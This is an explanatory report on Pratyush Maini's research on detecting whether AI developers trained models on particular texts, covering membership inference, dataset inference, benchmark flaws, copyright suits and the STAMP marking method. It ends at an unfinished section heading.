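# Pratyush Maini on training-data transparency, copyright and data ownership in AI

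## Who Pratyush Maini is and what the dispute is about

Pratyush Maini is a machine-learning researcher who studies how outsiders can find out which texts and images a developer used to build an AI model. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and is a founding member of DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. He has designed statistical tests for this purpose with several co-authors, and has also argued that some well-known tests by other researchers do not measure what they seem to measure. Such tests are useful to writers, newspapers and private individuals, many of whom suspect that AI companies took their material without asking. The companies rarely publish a list of what they used.

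### How training works and why the sources stay hidden

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer gathers a very large collection of documents, the training data, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. The finished model is a long list of numbers with no index of documents, so nobody can open it and look up its sources.

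DatologyAI reports that a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, about the length of 200 million books of 100,000 tokens each, made up only part of the training data for one model, Trinity Large. Developers typically train on huge amounts of unlicensed writing, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a large alternative assembled from public-domain and openly licensed text.

Developers used to be more open about their sources. Meta described the training data for its first LLaMA model in early 2023 but withheld such details for Llama 2 a few months later, and OpenAI released none for GPT-4. The reasons are partly commercial. In slides for a 2024 conference, Oren, Meister and colleagues called these datasets the industry's "secret sauce". The lawsuits are presumably another reason, since a published list of sources would make a plaintiff's work easier.

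Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) explained in *LLM Dataset Inference* why people outside the companies want to know what models were trained on. Training data contains copyrighted work, and they thought that using it without a licence could undermine creators' rights and discourage new work, because nobody pays the creators for what is free to read online. Their main example was *The New York Times*'s December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. Training data also contains personal information, and the people it describes may want it deleted more than they want payment.

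In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, brought together data-protection regulators and four academic experts, including Maini. Gray and Smith (2025) summarised the discussion in *Technologist Roundtable* without attributing remarks to individual speakers. They explained that deletion is difficult because removing a record from a training set does not change a model already trained on it, and retraining the model from scratch for every deletion request would cost too much.

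People who build benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, also have a stake, because a model that has trained on the test questions will score too high. *STAMP Your Content*, a 2025 paper by Saksham Rastogi, Maini and Danish Pruthi on marking texts before publication, mentions this worry alongside that of writers.

### Four claims that people run together

Public argument about training data tends to slide between four different claims:

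1. The developer trained the model on this passage.
2. The developer trained the model on this collection, such as a novelist's books or a newspaper's archive.
3. The model can reproduce the text.
4. The use was unlawful.

Claims 1 to 3 are questions of fact that experiments or documents can in principle settle, but measuring a model can't settle claim 4, which is a question of law.

The *Times* suit involves nearly all of this. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a thread that *Copyright Confrontation 1* reprints, counted four kinds of copying in the newspaper's allegations: copies in the training dataset, copies encoded in the model's parameters, memorized articles output in response to queries, and articles output through a browsing plug-in. The plug-in fetches an article from the web when the user asks, so it can show articles the model was never trained on. An article in the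 output is therefore weak evidence about training until someone has ruled out browsing.

The newspaper had stronger evidence for memorized articles. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a 127-page exhibit, filed by the newspaper's lawyers, in which GPT-4 was given only the opening sentences of *Times* articles and continued with long stretches of them word for word. The exhibit directly supports claim 3. It also supports claim 1 for those articles, since chance can't plausibly explain pages of identical prose. It is much weaker evidence for claim 2, because popular articles are copied across the web and the developer might have collected some of them from other sites.

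A model's output doesn't reliably show what was in its training data. Gray and Smith report that most companies now put filters between the model and the user, so a chatbot that declines to recite a novel may well have been trained on it. They add that a model trained only on non-copyrighted images may still be able to draw a copyrighted character.

How much each fact matters depends on the law, which is unsettled. AIhub's *Rethinking LLM Memorization* (2024), a post about a paper that Maini wrote with Avi Schwarzschild, Zhili Feng, Zachary Lipton and Zico Kolter, describes a range of positions on what breaches copyright, from the view that training on a protected text is already a violation to the view that there is no violation until the model repeats the text verbatim. Claim 1 or 2 is enough under the first view, while the second requires claim 3 and makes proof of training almost irrelevant.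 TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* notes that a British and a German court treated memorization quite differently in 2025. OpenAI continues to rely on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. An October 2026 entry in its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists the groups that had filed briefs in support of that position.

Researchers have noticed lawyers treating factual findings as answers to legal questions. Nicholas Carlini led some of the first work to extract training text from models. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he wrote that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they do not. This worries him because he wrote the papers about privacy and security, with cases in mind such as a hospital that trains a model on patient records and then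 releases the model.

### The terms that the tests use

Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on her latest book. A paragraph is a member if the company's training data included it, and a non-member otherwise. A paragraph she cut from the manuscript and never showed anyone is certainly a non-member.

She can use the paragraphs she cut as a held-out set, meaning comparable text that the developer cannot have used, and compare the printed text against it. The two sets have to be alike in everything except membership in the training data, or the comparison will pick up any other difference between them.

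Most tests start from the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it gives each a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss on the novelist's paragraph is a hint that the paragraph was in that data. It isn't proof, because a string of clichés is easy to predict even if the model was never trained on it.

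Researchers usually score how well a test separates members from non-members by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) rested a public accusation on an AUC in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. They used 34 books from O'Reilly Media and reported an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on paywalled text, which means the test put a random suspect item and a random comparison item in the expected order about 82% of the time. Such a result is evidence of training only if no other difference between the two groups, such as their dates, could have separated them. Maini and others found that several prominent tests on single texts fail because of such differences.

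The last term is the p-value, which is how often a result at least this strong would appear by chance if the developer had not used the data. Suppose the model predicts the novelist's printed chapters better than the ones she cut, with a p-value of 0.01. If the company had never used the book, a gap at least that large would appear in about one test in a hundred. This does not mean there is a 1% chance that the company is innocent, though a court could easily misread it that way. P-values come up mainly in dataset inference, the method Maini helped develop for testing whole collections.

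### What Maini has taught and said

In autumn 2024 Maini taught a half-semester elective at CMU, course 10-799, with Lipton, Kolter and Daphne Ippolito as advisers. The page for *Data Privacy, Memorization and Copyright in Generative AI* (2024) lists three themes: data privacy; memorization and the "unlearning" of copyrighted content; and legal issues and the detection of AI-generated material. The first class covered the printing press, and students read Walter Benjamin's essay on art in the age of mechanical reproduction. Later they split into attacking and defending teams. In one case study, they had to make an image generator forget Nintendo's top 100 Pokémon without damaging its other capabilities.

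For the legal part, Maini booked a guest lecture and assigned *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright and memorization by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. The next session was titled "What is Fair Learning?". Its two main readings were *Fair Learning* and *Unfair Learning*, and the class activity was an open discussion. Maini did not state on the page which side he takes. To explain why the course existed, he wrote that too many CMU students concentrate on building the best models, and that "we don't talk enough" about the data behind them or "think about artists as stakeholders in this process".

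He gave two talks in 2025 that touch on the subject, *Rethinking LLM Alignment* at Stanford on 8 May and *What Memorization Research Taught Me About Safety* on 19 July at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. He used the same abstract for both, promising to trace methods for measuring memorization, detecting unauthorized use of training data and checking whether unlearning has worked. He said this research helps clarify "emerging questions around copyright and ownership", but ownership was a side theme. The conclusion he announced was that developers should build models that are safe from the start instead of patching harmful ones afterwards.

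It was much closer to the centre on 2 December 2025, when Maini gave a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. His co-presenters were Cooper, who works across computer science and law, and Joseph C. Gratz, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster who litigates copyright and AI cases. The outline of *Data Privacy, Memorization, & Legal Implications in Generative AI* (2025) covers what counts as copying, why fair use is always decided case by case, and the extraction of long copyrighted passages from models. It lists "Can we detect training data?" under future research, so the three presenters evidently still considered the question open a year and a half after Maini's own paper on it. The outline is a joint document that does not attribute its parts to individual presenters, so it gives no basis for crediting any one point to Maini.

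### His posts, his funding and where his views are

In April 2026, Maini's homepage still described him as a PhD candidate at CMU and a founding member of DatologyAI, and listed no newer position. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026) lists his dissertation, *Responsible and Efficient Use of Web-Scale Data for Training Foundation Models*, under 2025. An OpenAI Cybersecurity Award pays for part of his research. A contract with DARPA, the American defence research agency, supported his work on the 2024 paper on dataset inference, and the paper's acknowledgements list Amazon, Apple and Meta among the research sponsors. OpenAI and Meta are defendants in copyright suits over AI training.

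DatologyAI describes its business as a "data refinery" that AI teams use to curate training data for their own models. Maini's publications fall on both sides of the dispute. Some cover how to filter and rephrase web text so that models learn more from it, and others cover how the owner of a text might prove that a developer used it.

He has published no full policy programme, and his views on ownership appear mostly in technical papers, nearly all of them joint work. The nearest thing to a proposal is in the 2024 paper, where Maini and colleagues imagine a writer accusing a model provider. A trusted third party, "such as law enforcement", gets access to the model's loss values and runs the test. They add that this would need a legal framework, because providers could otherwise refuse to let anyone query the model. Their claim that the third party could "resolve the dispute" this way goes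 too far, because the test addresses only claim 2. A provider that lost on that claim could still admit the use and plead fair use, and the writer would then have to win the legal argument as well.

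## Why tests on a single text do not show that it was used in training

The novelist from the earlier example could start by checking whether the model predicts one paragraph of her book suspiciously well. This test, called membership inference, is meant to establish claim 1, that the developer trained the model on this passage. It mostly fails on large language models, and several results that seemed to show otherwise came from unfair comparisons.

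### How the tests work

The simplest test uses the loss directly. The tester computes the model's loss L(x) on a text x, picks a threshold γ, and applies one rule:

call x a member if L(x) < γ

Testers normally set the threshold, γ, using texts that the developer cannot have used. A tester who accepts 5% false positives chooses γ so that 5% of these texts fall below it. If these texts are harder to predict than the suspect text for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold will be too lenient.

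Clichés also have a low loss, and a test called Min-K% Prob, which came out in 2023, tries to fix this by ignoring the easy words. It keeps only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = average of −log p over the K% least likely tokens

In a ten-token sentence with K = 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 3.45, however predictable the other eight are. As before, a score below γ means "member". The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while training text contains fewer of them.

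Other tests also correct for text that is easy to predict. One divides the model's loss by the text's compressed size, measured with the standard program zlib, and another subtracts the loss of a second "reference" model on the same text.

### Why one pass over the data leaves little trace

Developers usually pass over their data about once, so any one document accounts for a tiny share of the changes to the model's weights. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, studied how much this matters using Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The tests improved quickly early in training, then worked less well as the model went through more data. On another set of models, the tests worked better the more times the developer had repeated the data.

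They also found that the distinction between members and non-members is blurry. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out arXiv papers also appeared in the training data, so the model had trained on much of the wording of papers that count as non-members.

Maini had already proved a limit of this kind in a much simpler setting. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, analysed a linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. Some features are informative and D of them are pure noise. Training goes through each of m examples once, and a little of each example's noise ends up in the weights, which makes the classifier slightly more confident on those examples. A test on a single example then gives the right answer with probability

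Φ(√(D/2m))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(0) = 0.5. As m grows, the probability falls towards a coin flip. With D = 900 and m = 50,000 the formula gives about 0.54 (the three authors printed 0.526).

The theorem gives reason to expect the tests to do poorly on language models, but it doesn't prove that they must fail. Language models are not linear classifiers, and the theorem assumes that D stays fixed as the data grows, whereas developers tend to enlarge models and data together.

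### WikiMIA and the reversal test

WikiMIA is a benchmark released alongside Min-K% Prob. Its members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members are articles from 2023 onwards, which older models cannot have trained on. The labels are sound, but the two groups also differ in date, and so in topics, names and vocabulary.

In 2024 Maini and colleagues checked how much of the test's success came from the dates. On WikiMIA, Min-K% Prob had an AUC close to 0.7 against Pythia models. On Wikipedia text from the Pile, where the members and the held-out set come from the same distribution, its AUC was close to 0.5. Results also ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile, so a researcher who tried only one subset could easily have reported a score that was high by chance.

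Then they ran a reversal test:

1. They kept WikiMIA's new articles, which the Pythia models had never trained on.
2. They replaced its old articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out set, which is also old but which the models had never trained on either.
3. They ran Min-K% Prob again, with the old text as the suspect set.

Neither group was in the training data, so a valid membership test should have scored 0.5. The test being examined scored about 0.7, the same as with real members. A developer who had used none of the suspect text would therefore have got the same result as one who had used all of it.

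Duan and colleagues independently found the same thing. Their best test scored 0.579 on Wikipedia text for the largest Pythia model when members and non-members came from the same period. When they used non-members from August 2023 onwards instead, the same test's score on that model rose to 0.796.

Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr trained a classifier that only counts words and never queries the language model, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench*. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published membership test.

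### The critique of a prize-winning paper

Researchers kept using date-shifted benchmarks despite these warnings. In November 2024, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, gave a Best Paper Award to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, DC-PDD, adjusts the model's probability for each token by how common that token is in general. The paper also introduces PatentMIA, a benchmark of Chinese patents in which the non-members are again newer than the members.

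In *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Maini and Suri (2025) asked whether the method holds up and answered "No." They reported two experiments with DC-PDD, one on a fair split of the Pile's Wikipedia text and one that repeats the reversal test. Anshuman Suri was also a lead author of the Duan paper.

| Model | AUC, fair split | AUC, neither set used |
| --- | --- | --- |
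| Pythia-6.9B | 0.542 | 0.667 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.492 | 0.689 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.600 | 0.637 |

For all three models, DC-PDD separated the two groups better when there was no membership to detect. On the fair split for Pythia-6.9B it barely beat the plain loss, which scored 0.526.

They also objected to the award, arguing that prizes for work with known flaws encourage rushed research, set a bad precedent, and will eventually lead researchers to stop taking the prizes seriously. They have a point about the benchmark, since Duan and colleagues had published their warning nine months before the award. But prize committees have also rewarded criticism of these tests. In 2025, a group at Imperial College London won best paper at SaTML, a security conference, for a survey arguing that research on the tests is "rushing nowhere". Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to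 the critique.

### What this means for a lawsuit

Suppose a newspaper sues the developer of a model whose training data ends in 2023. The newspaper's expert takes 1,000 of its articles from 2019 and 1,000 from 2025, finds that the model predicts the older ones better, and reports an AUC of 0.70.

The developer's expert can answer that training on other newspapers' coverage of 2019 would have the same effect, because the same people and events appear in it. To show this, the expert compares articles that the newspaper wrote in 2019 but never published with the 2025 articles. If the AUC is again about 0.70, the newspaper's result reflects the difference in dates and is not evidence of copying.

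A fair test would compare the published 2019 articles with the unpublished ones, and it would probably find little difference between them. In Maini and Suri's fair test on Pythia-6.9B, the threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of texts not used in training correctly flagged only 7.1% of those that were. At those rates, if half the disputed articles were in the training data, the probability that a flagged article was among them would be 7.1 / (7.1 + 5), or about 59%, compared with 50% without the test.

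A negative result wouldn't show that the developer didn't use the text, either. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with words of similar meaning, and set the loss threshold to flag 10% of real non-members. That threshold flagged only about 2.5% of the altered texts. So if the newspaper tests a lightly edited version of an article the developer used, that version may look even less like a member than an article the developer never had.

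### The O'Reilly books

The study by Rosenblat and colleagues, which reported an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on paywalled text, also compares old material with new. They used a quiz called DE-COP, which doesn't require the model's loss. The model is given a passage of about 120 words from a book, along with three paraphrases written by another AI model, and has to pick the original. They repeated each quiz with the four options in all 24 orders, averaged the results for each book, and checked whether books from before the model's training cutoff scored higher than books from after it.

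They knew that changes in language over time could produce the same pattern, so they also ran the quiz on GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff, as a control. They reasoned that if changes in language explained GPT-4o's result, GPT-4o Mini should have shown it too, but it scored only 0.56 on paywalled text.

This is a sensible control but not a strong one. As they point out, a smaller model may remember less, and it may also be worse at recognizing dated language. The two models also differ a lot in how well they do on the quiz. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even in books published after its cutoff, while GPT-4o Mini did so 57% of the time.

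The sample is also smaller than the headline figure of 34 books suggests. According to their list of titles, the GPT-4o comparison used 19 books from 2020 to 2022 and five from 2024. An AUC of 0.82 therefore means that about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book came out in the expected order. Their 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.96 overlaps with the interval of 0.28 to 0.83 for GPT-4o Mini. For single paragraphs the AUC drops to 0.64, which fits the finding in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) that such tests work only when they pool many documents.

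Rosenblat and colleagues call their main finding preliminary. They add that OpenAI could have obtained the books they tested from LibGen, a pirate library that had all of them, but that some excerpts might also have come from users' queries. Their results are a good reason to ask OpenAI for its records, but they don't establish that it trained on any particular book. The results would be much stronger if the held-out set were unpublished O'Reilly text from 2020 to 2022.

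### How much newer tests have improved

Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, introduced CAMIA, which tracks the loss from token to token instead of averaging it. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post by the browser company Brave, where most of the team worked, gives an example. If a page has already mentioned Harry Potter several times, any decent model will predict "Potter" after "Harry". At the start of a text, the same prediction depends more on what the model memorized. CAMIA therefore measures how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates, and how far it drops when the text is repeated. On arXiv papers, with Pythia-2.8B, it identified 32% of the texts used in training at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 20% for earlier tests.

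Most of CAMIA's published results, however, come from a split that keeps only non-members that share little wording with the training data. Duan and colleagues created this split and warned that it makes the non-members unlike the members. Chang and colleagues ran their own word-counting check on it. For arXiv papers, the check scored 0.73 without using the model, while CAMIA's best score on the Pythia models was 0.82. On ordinary web pages, where word counts barely distinguish members from non-members, CAMIA scored between 0.51 and 0.59. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which proposes another new test, still relies on WikiMIA and a similarly filtered split.

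Two benchmarks from 2026 use fairer comparisons. Because developers shuffle their data before training, Wang and colleagues could take a copy of a Pythia model saved partway through training and compare text it had already been trained on with text used later. None of the six tests they ran on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored significantly above 0.5.

CAMIA was not one of those six, but Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) included it in *OLMo-Detect*. They ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. The zlib test, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best AUC, at 0.68. CAMIA scored 0.65 overall but only 0.54 on text from pre-training, the main stage of training, in which developers use most of their web text. DC-PDD, which Maini and Suri criticised,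 had the highest pre-training score of the 15 tests that need no labelled examples, at 0.61. It does about as well as its rivals on fair data, so its main problem was evidently the benchmark.

When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, rising for some tests and falling for others. An expert therefore can't correct the result of a mismatched comparison by subtracting a standard amount.

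The one exception they found was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which five of the better tests averaged 0.99 against the largest OLMo 3 model. The makers of a benchmark like this may be able to get useful evidence from single items, but novelists and newspapers probably can't, because the better tests averaged only 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on academic papers.

More computing power helps somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters to learn how a model's loss on a text depends on whether it was trained on that text. The resulting test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. To repeat this on a commercial model, an outsider would need similar training data and enough money to train many models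 of its size.

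## Dataset inference: testing a whole collection of texts

Dataset inference tests claim 2, that the developer trained the model on a given collection, by combining scores from many texts. A score that is barely better than guessing on one paragraph can be useful when averaged over a thousand, because averaging cancels most of the noise. Maini has worked on the method since 2021, and a later paper he co-wrote provides some of the most damaging evidence against his 2024 version.

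### A test for stolen models

Dataset inference began as a way to investigate suspected model theft. A company might train an image classifier on private data, then find a rival offering a suspiciously similar one. The rival may have copied the model, stolen the data, or sent the original many images and trained a new model on its answers. Maini and colleagues argued in 2021 that in all three cases the rival's model keeps some knowledge of the company's training data, so the company should test for that knowledge.

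A classifier's decision boundary is where its answer changes, for example from "cat" to "dog". Training tends to push this boundary away from the training examples. The owner measures how far her private examples lie from the suspect model's boundary and compares those distances with the distances for similar examples that she did not use for training. One version of the test uses only the model's answers and estimates the distance by taking random steps away from an image until the answer changes. With 50 private examples, an owner could identify a stolen model with more than 99% confidence.

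They also proved a result for the simple linear classifier described earlier, which has D features of pure noise. A test on its whole training set gives the right answer with probability

Φ(√D / 2√2)

The chance of error no longer depends on m, the number of training examples. With D = 900 it is about 1 in 10²⁶, whereas the test on a single example was barely more accurate than a coin flip.

The proof assumes that the owner tests the model's entire training set, so it helps a novelist less than it seems to. If she can test only n of the m training examples, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to roughly √(n/m) of its full value, which is a tiny fraction for one author's books in a web-sized corpus. Only experiments can show whether the method works for her.

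### The procedure for a book writer

In 2024 Maini and colleagues adapted the method to authors' claims against language model developers. They reasoned that a creator's body of work matters more in a copyright dispute than any one passage, and that unfair use usually involves many passages.

In their running example, a writer supplies passages from her published book as the suspect set, and passages from drafts that she never released as the held-out set. The test then works as follows:

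1. Divide each set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run the A halves through the model and compute 52 scores for each passage. They include the loss, Min-K% Prob, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and the effect of adding typos or swapping in synonyms. Many of them overlap.
3. Label the suspect passages 0 and the held-out passages 1, and fit a linear model that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score a weight.
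4. Apply those weights to the B halves, so that each passage gets a single number, and run a t-test on the two averages.

The method needs weights because no single score works on every kind of text. The score based on swapping synonyms, for example, did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts. It also needs the division into halves because a linear model with 52 weights will find some difference between any two collections of text, so only a difference that reappears in the B halves counts as evidence.

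With μ for the average in the B halves, the two hypotheses are:

H₀ (not used): μ(suspect) ≥ μ(held-out)

H₁ (used): μ(suspect) < μ(held-out)

If the t-test can't reject H₀, the result is inconclusive and does not clear the developer.

One random division might be lucky, so they repeat the test with ten and combine the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten runs with p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.096, just under the threshold of 0.1, while ten runs at 0.02 combine to about 0.18 and fail. A single run at 0.1 is also enough to fail the test. The rule therefore makes it hard to pass because of a lucky division of the data, but it doesn't protect against a bad held-out set, because all ten runs use the same one.

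### The results, and what a threshold of 0.1 is worth

On the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the combined p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile tested, and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 passages were enough for more than half the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. The signal was stronger in larger models and in models whose training data contained duplicates.

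To look for false positives, they compared two halves of the Pile's held-out text, neither of which the models had trained on. No p-value fell below 0.1.

This result is encouraging, but the check is small. A test that gives false positives 10% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of giving none in 20 comparisons. The researchers also used 500 passages a side instead of 1,000, which makes any difference harder to detect. They had tried other ways of handling outliers, which produced false positives on some parts of the Pile, before settling on one that did not.

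A threshold of 0.1 would be lenient in court. Even if the test were otherwise sound, it would allow one false accusation for every ten innocent developers tested. If ten authors each tested a developer that had used none of their books, the chance of at least one positive result would be about 65%. An arbiter could insist on 0.001 instead, and many of the Pile results would pass easily. But a stricter threshold only helps if the p-values are right, which depends on the held-out set.

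The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, though a developer may have collected only part of an archive. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, found that the 2021 version could answer "used" when a model had trained on 50% of a dataset and "not used" at 60%. They estimate the share instead, by running a test on each item and correcting for its error rates:

share used = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

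Their error stayed below 0.1 on image classifiers, but the formula is much less useful when the single-item test is weak. In Maini and Suri's fair test on Pythia-6.9B, the two rates were 7.1% and 5%, so the denominator would be 0.021. A one-percentage-point error in the share flagged would move the estimate by nearly 50 points.

### Three conditions and an arbiter

When Maini announced the 2024 paper that June, he described a framework to "reliably detect" the use of a dataset. The paper itself attaches three conditions:

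- The suspect set and the held-out set come from the same distribution.
- The held-out set is strictly private, so that none of it can have reached the developer.
- The tester has access to the model's loss.

The Pythia experiments met all three because the makers of the Pile had set aside a random part of it and the models are open. "Reliably" is a fair description of those results, but it would be a much bigger claim about a novelist testing a commercial chatbot.

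The arbiter, a trusted third party, is supposed to close some of this gap by obtaining the loss values under a new legal framework. In 2021, Maini and colleagues had imagined a neutral arbitrator, "such as a court", with access to both companies' models. In the 2024 version, the arbiter also has to check before any testing that the author's two sets are comparable. This check may well be the harder job, because an author who hands over clumsy early drafts could make her printed book look like training data.

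### Drafts, and the problem of Harry Potter

The main objection came three months later from Gautam Kamath and the three researchers who had built the word-counting classifier for WikiMIA. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a finished article differs from its drafts in quality, completeness and structure. A model may predict the finished article better without having trained on either, in which case the test has detected the effects of editing rather than training.

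They think a second problem is more serious. If J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, she could as easily have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. The unused version would be an ideal held-out text, identical to the book except for a random choice. But a model whose developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data and kept Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because the web has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

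The false positive rate that matters is therefore

Pr(positive result | model trained on everything except this collection)

Measuring the rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the collection, on data that the developer keeps secret. Zhang and colleagues add that good results on Pythia show a low rate only for those models and texts.

The Harry Potter problem matters more for famous works. Hardly anyone quotes an obscure blog, so publishing one changes little else on the web. Newspapers and best-selling novelists are much more exposed, and they have brought some of the best-known lawsuits.

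However, the 2024 test can give false positives on obscure blogs. For *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and trained a small Pythia model further on 450 of them. They then ran the test on posts that the model had never trained on, with other unused posts as the held-out set. In all five variants of the experiment, the test wrongly reported that the model had trained on the posts being tested. The p-value was 0.002 in one variant and below 0.001 in the other four, so a stricter threshold would hardly have helped.

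Shuffling had ruled out a difference in dates. They blame the differences in topic and vocabulary between posts. The t-test probably makes this worse, because it treats passages as independent, and 25 passages from one post carry much less independent information than 25 from different posts. Chapters of a novel would have the same problem.

### Machine-written text as the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues proposed a fix that doesn't need drafts. They cut the author's published text into short passages of at most 64 tokens and train a language model on some of them. They split each remaining passage in two, give the model the beginning, and have it write a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated endings become the held-out set.

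The invented endings have to be hard to tell from real ones. A small classifier could separate GPT-4's paraphrases of the text from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.52 for the invented endings.

Even a small difference can produce a false accusation, so they added a correction. One classifier tries to tell real endings from invented ones using only the text. A second also gets the suspect model's scores. Both have the same text, so if the second does significantly better, the improvement should come from the suspect model having trained on the real endings.

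On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. On 16 parts of the Pile, every answer was correct at a threshold of 0.05, though the margin was thin. Zhao and colleagues write that all the p-values for unused text were above 0.1, but their detailed results include four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the 2024 paper's threshold, those would have been four false accusations out of 16.

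This version can help authors whose work is already published. It still requires the model's scores and a lot of text. The 2,000 passages set aside for the classifiers and the final test could total 128,000 tokens, longer than many novels, and that excludes the text used to train the generator. It also doesn't fully solve the Harry Potter problem, since a model trained on reviews that quote a famous line may assign that line a higher probability than an invented one. Other researchers are still trying to remove the need for a held-out set, as in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026).

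### Marking a text before publication

An author who plans ahead can avoid most of these difficulties. Zhang and colleagues showed that the false positive rate is easy to bound if the author picks the published version at random from N candidates and that choice affects nothing else in the training data. If a model never trained on the text, the published version has at most a k/N chance of ranking among the k most predictable candidates. A newspaper could, for instance, hide a random nine-digit number in each article's web page. If the real number was later more predictable to the model than 99% of the alternatives, the false positive rate would be 1%.

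Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi applied a similar idea to ordinary prose in *STAMP Your Content*. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time with a different secret key. At every word, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the rewriting model leans slightly towards green words. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later she computes, for each document,

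d = perplexity(public version) − average perplexity(private versions)

where perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A t-test then checks whether d is below zero on average. Because the test compares versions of the same document, differences in topic between documents matter much less than they did with the blog posts.

They tried this by further training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens of text that included four benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the total. They also ran the 2024 test, using unseen questions from those benchmarks as its held-out set.

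| Benchmark | p-value, 2024 test | p-value, STAMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.02 | 0.00012 |
| ARC-C | 0.53 | 0.00028 |
| MMLU | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.0000066 |

The 2024 test missed two of the four. STAMP also detected 44 posts from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* (p = 0.0024) and 500 research paper abstracts (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹²), again in a model the three researchers had trained themselves. The p-values for marked text that this model had not trained on ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, so the lowest would again have been a false positive at a threshold of 0.1.

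It is uncertain how well this carries over to commercial models. The signal weakened as the researchers added other training text. It levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, but commercial training runs can be thousands of times larger. The researchers expect larger models to memorize more, which would strengthen the signal.

The drawback is that the author has to publish a machine's rewording of her work. When researchers reviewed rewritten versions of 40 of their own abstracts, they preferred the new version in 4 cases, accepted 24 without changes, and wanted changes to the other 12. Rewording may be tolerable for an abstract or a set of exam questions, but most novelists would presumably refuse it.

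STAMP cannot test works that are already published. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi call this a fundamental limitation shared by existing statistical methods, because a valid test requires knowing how the compared texts were produced. Yet Maini's paper with Zhao, which appeared at the same 2025 conference, offers a statistical method for those works. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the four near misses on the Pile are a reason to take the more cautious one seriously.

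### Tests that use only the model's replies

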